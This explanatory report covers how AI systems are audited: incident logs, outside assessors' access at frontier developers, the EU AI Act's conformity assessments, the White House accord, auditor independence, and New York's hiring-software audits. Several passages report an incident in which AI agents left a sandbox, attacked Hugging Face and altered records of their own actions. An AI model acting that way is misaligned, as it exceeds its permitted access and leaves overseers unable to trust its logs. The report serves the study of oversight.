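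Auditors can also use past incidents to check whether an audit covers the right kinds of harm. Brundage and colleagues compared their four risk categories with the 300 most recent cases in the AI Incident Database. The only cases that did not fit involved systems outside frontier AI, such as driverless cars, or harm that was not very significant. This check cannot identify a kind of harm that has never been recorded in the database.

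Auditors can also use logs to look for incidents that a company did not record or report. Reading a random sample works poorly for rare events. If an auditor reads 300 of a hospital's 50,000 rankings from one year and finds no dangerous errors, then by the 3/*n* rule, the rate of such errors could still be as high as 1%, or 500 errors that year.

It is more efficient for the auditor to run a targeted search, such as for every patient whom a nurse moved up at least ten places and who then went to intensive care. Suppose this search finds 40 dangerous errors across several hospitals, and only 10 of them appear in the company's own incident register. This means the register contains about a quarter of the errors. If it lists 30 errors in total, the true number is probably about 120, of which 60 appear in neither the register nor the auditor's search.

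Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area. The calculation assumes that an error's chance of appearing on one list does not depend on whether it is on the other. But the most obvious errors tend to appear on both lists, so the true total may be higher than 120.

An auditor of a frontier developer would compare the raw logs, the company's internal list of incidents, and what the company told the authorities or the public. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents but publicly disclosed only 27. An auditor with access to the internal list could have noticed a gap like that without a subpoena and judged whether the undisclosed incidents were minor.

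The auditor also has to consider whether the logs are accurate, since some of OpenAI's agents altered records of their own actions during the Hugging Face attack. Logs that neither the agents nor the staff can change without leaving a trace would help. Until companies have such logs, the auditor can compare the existing ones with other evidence, such as customer complaints, network records and what employees say in confidence.

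### What frontier developers have let outsiders see

In autumn 2026, frontier developers began to give outside assessors more access. METR (2026) had fairly limited access when it tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. It had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe the two organisations' plans to work inside OpenAI.

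| Assessment | Duration | Access | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days with the model | The model with visible reasoning, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one staff interview | Anthropic could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| METR, AI research at Anthropic | 11 weeks | Data on model performance, computing and staffing; staff surveys; about 15 interviews | No unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models; Anthropic could redact non-public information |
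| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks from early December | Several models, including at least one internal one; raw reasoning; past transcripts; safety documents | OpenAI decides on further requests and can seek redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 4 months | Six staff working inside the company on training, evaluations and internal use | Access within an agreed scope |

The Mythos test resembles an AAL-1 audit. The 11-week assessment had some features of AAL-2, but it focused on one question rather than the company's safety practices as a whole. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

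Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that estimate, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe the important redactions, so readers know roughly what is missing.

The same access let METR disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That judgement depended on how much the models were helping Anthropic's researchers, which an outsider with only the public model would have found very hard to assess.

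Assessors can learn more by comparing companies. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could publish.

Developers have since promised to go further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like" access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire as its first assessors. Access still differs between assessors, and Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

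Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. However, the agreement prevents it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because an unreleased model did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found a similar danger in another internal model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

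## Who performs audits and who checks the auditors

Who hires auditors largely determines what they may see and publish, as Transluce's agreement with OpenAI illustrates. Other arrangements give auditors more freedom but usually less access.

### Who chooses, who pays and who sees the result

| Auditor | Who chooses | Who pays | Usual access | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | The company | The company | Potentially everything | Managers and, in some companies, the board |
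| Firm or nonprofit that the developer invites | The company | Usually the company | Whatever the contract allows | The company first; outsiders often get a summary |
| Notified body | The provider, from the designated bodies | The provider | Documents and data; the model itself as a last resort | The provider and the authorities |
| Government institute | The government, with the developer's agreement | Taxpayers | Negotiated; can include unreleased models | The government and the developer; sometimes the public |
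| Researchers without the company's consent | The researchers | Employers, grants or the researchers themselves | What any customer gets | Everyone, if they publish |

Internal auditors can read any document and question any engineer without negotiating a contract, but managers can ignore what they find. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. An internal team that reports directly to the board is harder to ignore, but it still works for the company it audits.

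An outside firm has less to lose from a bad result than the audited company's staff, but it may want to be hired again. Refusing payment only partly removes this conflict of interest. METR took no fee for investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but its investigators admitted that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators.

Government institutes are financially independent of developers but rely on them for access when testing is voluntary, as it was when British and American government testers found safety problems before release. A government may also want a favourable result for political reasons, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of both political and commercial influence.

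Researchers who test a product without permission have no obligations to the company. They can test a public chatbot as long as the company does not close their accounts for breaking its terms of use, but they could not test the triage program unless a hospital gave them access.

### What Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU requires a "conformity assessment" for AI used to underwrite loans, decide eligibility for social benefits or determine medical care. For loans and benefits, the provider carries out the assessment itself. AI that determines medical care needs an outside assessment only if it is also a medical device of a kind that requires one. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) makes a common mistake when it says that all three uses require an external assessment before sale.

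Article 43 of the Act sets out who assesses what:

| System | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, courts and elections | The provider |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), if the provider has fully applied the official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
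| Annex III, point 1, if those standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law names, which is often a notified body |

Providers of systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III must use the procedure called internal control, which does not require an outside body to be involved before sale. They may also choose to hire an auditor.

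Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the three checks that the Act requires for internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies. It then verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. If it is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity.

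The triage program falls under point 5, so its provider would assess it. If the documentation wrongly stated that the program handles missing readings correctly, the provider would be checking its own false statement, and none of the three steps requires anyone to test the program by deleting an oxygen value. The Act's separate testing requirements might lead a careful engineer to run that test, but a careless company could sign the declaration without it.

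Self-assessment carries some legal risk. National authorities can demand the documentation later, and they can fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties as a provider. But authorities need a reason to investigate, and with the triage program they might not have one until someone dies.

**Biometrics.** This category includes software that identifies people at a distance by their faces. A provider can assess such a system itself only if it has applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU has officially recognised, or common specifications, which the Commission adopts as a substitute. It must use a notified body if neither exists, if it has applied only part of a standard, or if it has not applied existing common specifications. If the EU has recognised a standard with a restriction, the notified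 body assesses the restricted part.

The provider may choose any notified body, unless the system is meant for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions. For those systems, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and can get full access to the data used for training and testing. If it finds the provider's tests unsatisfactory, it must run its own. It can examine the trained model only after every other reasonable way of checking compliance has failed. Casper and colleagues call access to documentation and data "outside-the-box" access, and full access to the model itself "white-box" access.

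For regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the product law, and whoever carries out the assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements, including those for quality management. The current wording is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The European Commission's online edition of *Article 43* still shows the old wording.

A high-risk AI component in a product does not automatically require assessment by a notified body. EU toy law, for example, lets a manufacturer assess its own toy if it follows the harmonised standards. A toy maker that adds an AI safety component keeps that option only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

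**Changes after the assessment.** A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. The triage company could therefore describe monthly retraining on new hospital records in its first assessment, then retrain for years without a new one. This relies on the company to notice if retraining makes the rankings worse.

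The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law from Parliament. In deciding, it must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It will have little evidence about internal control for years, because the high-risk rules do not start to apply until December 2027.

### Missing standards and too few notified bodies

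A system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement that the standard covers. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, but by October 2026 only the one on quality management had appeared. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. Developers of these models can follow the voluntary code of practice, but this does not give them the same presumption.

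If the standards are still missing in December 2027 and the Commission has adopted no common specifications, every new biometric system on the list will need assessment by a notified body. So will AI products whose makers would otherwise have assessed them themselves. The delay would therefore add work for the notified-body system, which is also behind schedule.

The Act's rules on designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025. A year later, the European Union postponed the high-risk rules, citing slow progress in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements as one reason. It also made designation easier. For example, a body that already certifies medical devices can submit a single application under both the Act and the medical device law, if the latter provides for one. Each designation lists the kinds of AI the body is competent to assess and covers only those.

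Bodies that already work under product laws can temporarily assess high-risk AI if the authorities have checked their independence and expertise. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the law's preamble, this temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for regulated products take effect. It helps manufacturers that seek an early assessment, but those that wait until summer 2028 will need a body that has completed the full designation process.

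EU states also check the notified bodies through national authorities, which designate them, monitor them and can withdraw their designation. The Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider and bars it from consulting on the systems it assesses. A notified body must also tell the others when it refuses a certificate, which makes it harder for a provider to keep applying to different bodies until one approves its system. The provider still chooses and pays the notified body.

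### The White House accord

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 43. Instead, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary commitment on frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits for each company:

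- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that problems get fixed.

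The accord set no dates. On 3 December the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of its subsidiary xAI, agreed to the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
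| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check that the company is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The last commitment is weaker than the rest. The White House said the companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

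The companies have to hire an auditor by New Year, but they have set no date for the auditor to finish. The minimum standards for the controls are due a month after the auditor arrives, so an auditor who starts in December may have no agreed standards to audit against.

Even with standards in place, the auditor's task is narrow. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes it as assessing whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The company decides what counts as intended. If OpenAI had intended only to detect agents within a week of their leaving its sandbox, its monitoring could have worked as intended while the agents were attacking Hugging Face. In a stricter audit, the auditor would also judge whether what the company intended was good enough.

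The published terms do not settle several other questions:

- who is qualified to act as an auditor, and how independent that auditor must be
- what access the auditor gets, and what level of assurance the audit should reach
- how often the company must repeat the audit
- whether anyone outside the company sees the result.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. One company might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree a scope that leaves out its biggest risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent review of their work. Desai has a commercial interest in the matter because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms. The examples are still plausible, and nothing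 in the accord would prevent them.

A company faces no penalty for missing a deadline or never hiring an auditor. Duball reports that the administration announced no way of enforcing the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". The signatories accepted that lawmakers might write the commitments into law. For now, the main sanction is embarrassment, although a company that falsely claimed to have passed an audit might face a case under consumer-protection law.

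### State laws and Anthropic's bill

California's SB 53 is nearly the reverse of the accord, with penalties but no required outside audit. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use outside assessors. New York's amended RAISE Act takes much the same approach from January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

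If a company copied the accord's promise to hire an external auditor into the framework it publishes under SB 53, breaking that promise could become a violation of California law. A cautious company lawyer might advise against copying it for that reason. Someone must also enforce the penalty, and enforcement has been a weakness of New York City's law on audits of hiring software.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators of frontier models to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override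 some state laws, but the company said it would rewrite that part because the wording was not precise enough.

A reasonable objection to licences is that few people can do this work, and a board that borrowed its criteria from accountancy might exclude a small nonprofit like METR while admitting a large firm with little experience of AI. But without licences or some other check, a developer could choose the most lenient evaluator, and nobody could disqualify that evaluator. The high bar for blocking a model makes this worse, because a critical audit would give the government evidence for a court case but would not by itself delay a release.

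### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The objection to letting companies hire their own auditors is that a strict auditor may lose the client. The best test of this is a two-year field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat already required factories with a high potential to pollute to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and sent the results to the state regulator. The researchers and the regulator randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they changed several things at once:

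- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements, a step known as a back-check.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

The researchers used back-checks in both groups to compare auditors' reports with the factories' actual emissions. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke. The back-checks found that 59% did, so at least 52% of factories had received a false pass. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where an auditor would put a number invented to satisfy the regulator.

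Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked in both groups during the same period. They reported more honestly at the factories where the researchers had assigned and paid them, which differences in skill or character between auditors cannot explain.

Factories in the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical variation between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

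The experiment is strong evidence because factories were randomly assigned to the new system. It cannot show which changes mattered most, since the factories received them all together. If back-checks produced most of the improvement, AI companies could perhaps go on choosing their auditors, as long as someone repeated part of each audit. But back-checks alone would achieve much less than the full package if most of the improvement came from the central fee.

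Some of the lesson should carry over to AI audits. A second team could rerun 3,000 stored cases on the same version of the triage program, just as an engineer can measure the same chimney again a few days later. A judgement about whether a company's managers take safety seriously is much harder to back-check, because two honest auditors might disagree.

Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator that received every report and could close a factory. The White House accord provides neither. Honest audits might still persuade a board to act, but the fall in pollution is weaker evidence of the accord's likely effects than the fall in false reports.

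### Four ways to make auditors more independent

The main proposals are accreditation, rotation, pooled fees and liability. Each has drawbacks, and several would worsen the shortage of auditors. Good auditors need to understand both AI and corporate governance, and Kahn notes that AI companies often hire such people away with lucrative offers. Miles Brundage, who now runs a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, suggested to Kahn that teams combining people from accountancy, cybersecurity, AI safety nonprofits and universities could fill the gap.

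An accrediting body would check auditors' competence and independence, and could withdraw its approval. Firms that already hold accreditations are keen on this. The summary of Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor's opinion piece about the accord, argues that a credible market protects auditors who work carefully from "being undercut by those who don't." The writer also has an interest in the outcome, but the argument is sound if cheap, careless audits would otherwise win the business. Accreditation can also be used to keep out competitors.

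Accreditation is useful mainly because an auditor can lose it. Suppose a false pass is worth $300,000 to an audit firm in repeat business, and losing its accreditation would cost it $3 million. If a back-check always exposes a false pass, back-checking slightly more than one audit in ten makes lying unprofitable. If a back-check exposes only half of them, the rate has to exceed one in five. Without back-checks, the firm's accreditation is never at risk, so lying remains profitable.

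If auditors must rotate every few years, they have less reason to please the client, and the next auditor may discover what the last one missed. But frontier developers are so complicated that a new team could spend months learning how one works, and with only a handful of qualified organisations, auditors might simply swap clients. US law on financial audits requires the partner in charge to change every five years but lets the firm stay, a compromise that would suit AI better than rotating firms.

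Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. These would reduce conflicts of interest but temporarily keep some of the best-qualified people out of auditing. Disclosing financial ties takes almost no effort and keeps nobody out of auditing, so it is the obvious place to start. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, also have an interest in how the auditing market develops.

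Under **pooled fees**, developers would pay into a fund, and an independent body would assign and pay the auditors. This remedy is the closest to the Gujarat experiment. Brundage and colleagues want urgent research on such alternatives, but they do not make adopting one a condition for starting audits.

The cost would be small. At about $1 million each, AAL-2 audits of the accord's six companies would cost $6 million. Repeating a fifth of the work as a back-check would bring the total to $7.2 million, or $1.2 million per company. Confidentiality is a harder problem. A developer would have to show its most valuable secrets to an auditor it had not chosen, perhaps one that had worked for a rival the year before. The developer could reasonably ask to exclude an auditor with a specific conflict, but if it could exclude auditors without giving a reason, it would be choosing its own auditor again.

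Random assignment would still work with few auditors, because its purpose is to stop the developer from rewarding a favourable report. It would fail if auditors also sold other services to the developers, since a company could then reward them through a different contract. The fund's rules would have to forbid such sales, and some organisations would have to give up that income to take part.

If victims could sue an auditor for a careless report, the auditor would have a financial reason to be careful. The EU requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but lawsuits against them are not easy to win. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, was certifying its quality system. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make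 surprise inspections, test devices or examine business records, but must act if it has evidence that a device may break the rules. Whether patients can claim damages depends on national law.

Heavy liability would drive auditors away while there are still too few of them. An auditor earning $1 million in fees could not accept liability for a cyberattack that caused $1 billion in damage. Capping liability at several times the fee, except in cases of fraud, would keep some of the incentive to audit carefully without making the work uninsurable.

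These remedies don't apply to most high-risk systems in the EU, because nobody outside the company audits them before sale. The closest equivalent would be random checks by the authorities. Suppose an authority randomly picked 50 self-assessed systems a year and reran part of each provider's tests. The triage company would not know whether its program would be picked, so it would have a reason to test what happens when the oxygen field is empty before signing its declaration. The results would also give the Commission the evidence it needs to decide whether internal control is working.

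## Audits of hiring and face-analysis software

In the EU, companies that sell software for screening job applicants will assess it themselves. New York City has required a yearly independent audit of such software since July 2023, and was the first place in the world to require one for commercial algorithms. Researchers and state auditors have since examined how well the requirement works. An older pair of audits of face-analysis software is one of the few cases in which someone retested the same products after publishing the first results.

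### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. The law covers software that uses machine learning or statistics to score, rank or classify people who apply for a job or are up for promotion. Before using such a tool for a job based at an office in the city, an employer must do three things:

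- make sure that an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit of the tool within the past year
- publish a summary of the results on its website
- give candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice.

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows the audit requirement to cases where the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40% and an interview 60% therefore needs no audit, but would need one if it swapped the weights.

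The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor, although one of them normally hires the auditor. The city does not approve auditors. Employers that break the law face penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law places no duties on the vendor.

The law does not define an acceptable result. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ, employers do not have to act on a bad audit. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but different agencies enforce them.

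### The impact ratio

Every audit centres on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most often selected group. Suppose a retailer's software picks 210 of 600 male applicants and 120 of 400 female applicants for interview. The selection rates are 35% for men and 30% for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.86.

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method may be harming a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 does not adopt it. In one of DCWP's worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144.

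Auditors calculate the ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of picking people, they calculate it from the share of each group that scores above the median. This method can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the ratio is 1. But the 100 highest scorers might include 80 men and 20 women, so an employer that interviews only them would have a ratio of 0.25.

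A good ratio also does not mean that the tool picks suitable people. Software that chose applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1 in any large group. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, add that a tool's output shows who ranked highly but not who was offered the job. They run a firm that sells these audits, so they have no obvious reason to understate what audits can do.

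### How the data can change the ratio

The retailer's ratio of 0.86 leaves out applicants who did not state their sex. Suppose there were 200 of them and the software picked 40. If 140 were women, 24 of whom were picked, the women's overall rate falls to 144 of 540 and the men's to 226 of 660. The ratio is then 0.78, below four-fifths. If only 60 were women and the software still picked 24 of them, women are selected at a slightly higher rate than men. The published figure is the same in both cases, and the city does not let auditors guess the missing information from names or other clues.

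Pooling data from several employers can hide a disparity at one of them. For example, an insurer's software might select 20 of 200 women and 40 of 200 men, so that the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.50. If nine other employers use the same tool and together select 540 of 1,800 women and 560 of 1,800 men, the combined rates are 28% and 30%, and the ratio is 0.93. The insurer may rely on the 0.93 as long as it gave the auditor its own data. An employer that has never used the tool may rely entirely on other employers' data. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does not require the employers to be hiring for similar jobs.

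Auditors may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. DCWP's main worked example has 2,571 applicants, including 17 Native American women. The tool picked seven of these women, giving them an impact ratio of 0.789. This is the only ratio below 0.8 in the example, and the auditor could omit it.

The exception makes statistical sense, because picking one more of those 17 women would have raised their ratio to 0.90. But some groups will fall under 2% nearly every time. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino reproduce census figures in which Native Americans and Pacific Islanders together make up well under 1% of the city's population. They complain that the law "systematically excludes" such groups, which is a slight overstatement, since leaving them out is optional and the summary must still give the group's selection rate. Auditors could deal with small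 groups better by combining several years of data on the same version of a tool.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues describe how 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13, about 3%.

These numbers are low for a city where many large employers use hiring software, but they do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool has too little influence on hiring decisions to be covered by the law. It might have sent notices by email, or posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. It might also be breaking the law, for instance by withholding an embarrassing audit. Outsiders cannot tell which of these is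 true, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

The employer's freedom to decide may also explain why the published results look so good. Of the 386 impact ratios in the study's 13 distinct reports, 96% were above 0.8. An employer that sees a ratio of 0.6 has a strong reason not to publish it, because a single violation of Local Law 144 could cost at most $547,500 over a full year, while publishing the ratio might help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

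### What 116 published audits contained

In a later study, *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They needed hundreds of hours to find 44 reports, which covered 116 audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published an audit. The city keeps no central list, and some employers erased earlier results by posting a new audit at the same web address as the old one.

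In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because each audit reports many ratios. DCWP's main example has 23. If each of those had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. All the low ratios in the 116 audits involved race, or race and sex together, rather than sex alone.

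Missing information was a bigger problem than low ratios. Some applicants' race or sex was unknown in 83% of the audits, and in several audits the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. To calculate how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed for each group that every unknown applicant belonged to it and that the tool had rejected them all. For women who applied to the retailer, the tool would then have selected 120 out of 600 instead of 120 out of 400, lowering the ratio from 0.86 to 0.57. On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

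That is a worst case, and it cannot be true of every group at once. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that applicants whose group was unknown were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share of ratios that could have been below 0.8 fell to 28%. Both figures show that a published ratio of 0.86 establishes little when the auditor does not know which groups many of the applicants belonged to. They are not estimates of how many tools discriminate.

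Some audits barely tested the tool. When an employer has too little real data, the auditor may use "test data", but the city sets no rules for what counts as test data. About 16% of the reports used it, and in at least one, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores average out about the same for every group, so such an audit would probably find little bias in any product.

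Other audits lacked basic facts. Employers must publish the date they began using the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find it in 86% of the audits. In 62% they could not tell what job the tool was for. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools made by the vendor HireVue that appeared to share some underlying results. The rules on pooled data may allow this, but an applicant to JetBlue could not tell how much of the audit concerned JetBlue.

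Many employers also did not seem to keep their audits up to date. Of 25 reports from 2023, the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13, and some of those used data from the same period as the 2023 report. An employer that had stopped using its tool would not need a new audit, so the other 12 may not all be violations.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

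The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same 32 companies where DCWP had found one problem. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results. Both work for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected and would gain from stricter enforcement.

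Both reviews covered only companies that researchers had already identified through their published audits. The reviews therefore left out the companies most likely to be breaking the law, those that use a covered tool and publish nothing. The 17 potential violations are evidence that even employers who try to comply often get something wrong, but they cannot be used to estimate the city's violation rate.

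DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few, perhaps partly because complaints got lost. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, 75% of them never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. More fundamentally, rejected applicants who received no notice have no way of knowing that software was involved, so they don't know they have grounds to complain.

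DCWP had never been eager to enforce the law. In June 2025, its then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that it lacked expertise in AI and discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The city's technology office had experts who could help, but DCWP did not consult them when it judged possible violations.

DCWP told the Comptroller that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is true, but DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and missed most of the potential problems, so it would not have such evidence. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints, closer reviews and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to take the steps most likely to uncover employers who publish nothing: studying why so few people complain, setting up a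 process for finding violations without a complaint, and fully investigating the potential violations that the Comptroller had found.

The department's enforcement may have become stricter since then. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a focus on pricing, subscriptions and algorithmic decisions. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But no penalty under Local Law 144 seems to have become public in 2026. In August, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still warned employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk.

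### Whether hiring has changed

Nobody seems to have measured whether Local Law 144 has changed who gets hired. Wright and colleagues considered it impossible to know whether the law was reducing discrimination, increasing it or only making it harder to monitor. The published audits cannot be used to measure the law's effect on hiring, because they began with the law and contain no earlier data. They also come from employers who chose to publish, and they cover only the software's output, not who was hired.

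A researcher with employers' own records could compare how the share of women and minority applicants hired for the same job changed after July 2023 in Manhattan, where the law applies, and in New Jersey, where it does not. If a vendor had improved its software for all customers, however, hiring would have changed in both places and the comparison would miss the change.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires the city to conduct its own study of how these tools affect the hiring and work of city employees. The study will not cover the private employers that publish most of the audits, and the law sets no deadline for it. Connecticut has decided against compulsory audits. Its new law will require employers to tell applicants about automated tools from October 2027, although courts may consider an employer's own bias testing in discrimination cases.

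### The face-analysis audits

The better evidence that an audit can change a product comes from an audit that no company commissioned. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested three commercial programs that label a photographed face as male or female, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++.

Developers had been testing face-analysis programs on collections of photographs that showed mostly light-skinned people. *Gender Shades*, the paper on the first audit, reports that light-skinned people made up 79.6% of one widely used collection and 86.2% of another. On the second, a program that got 1% of lighter faces and 20% of darker faces wrong would have an overall error rate of only 3.6%. The researchers therefore assembled a new collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, balanced by gender and skin tone.

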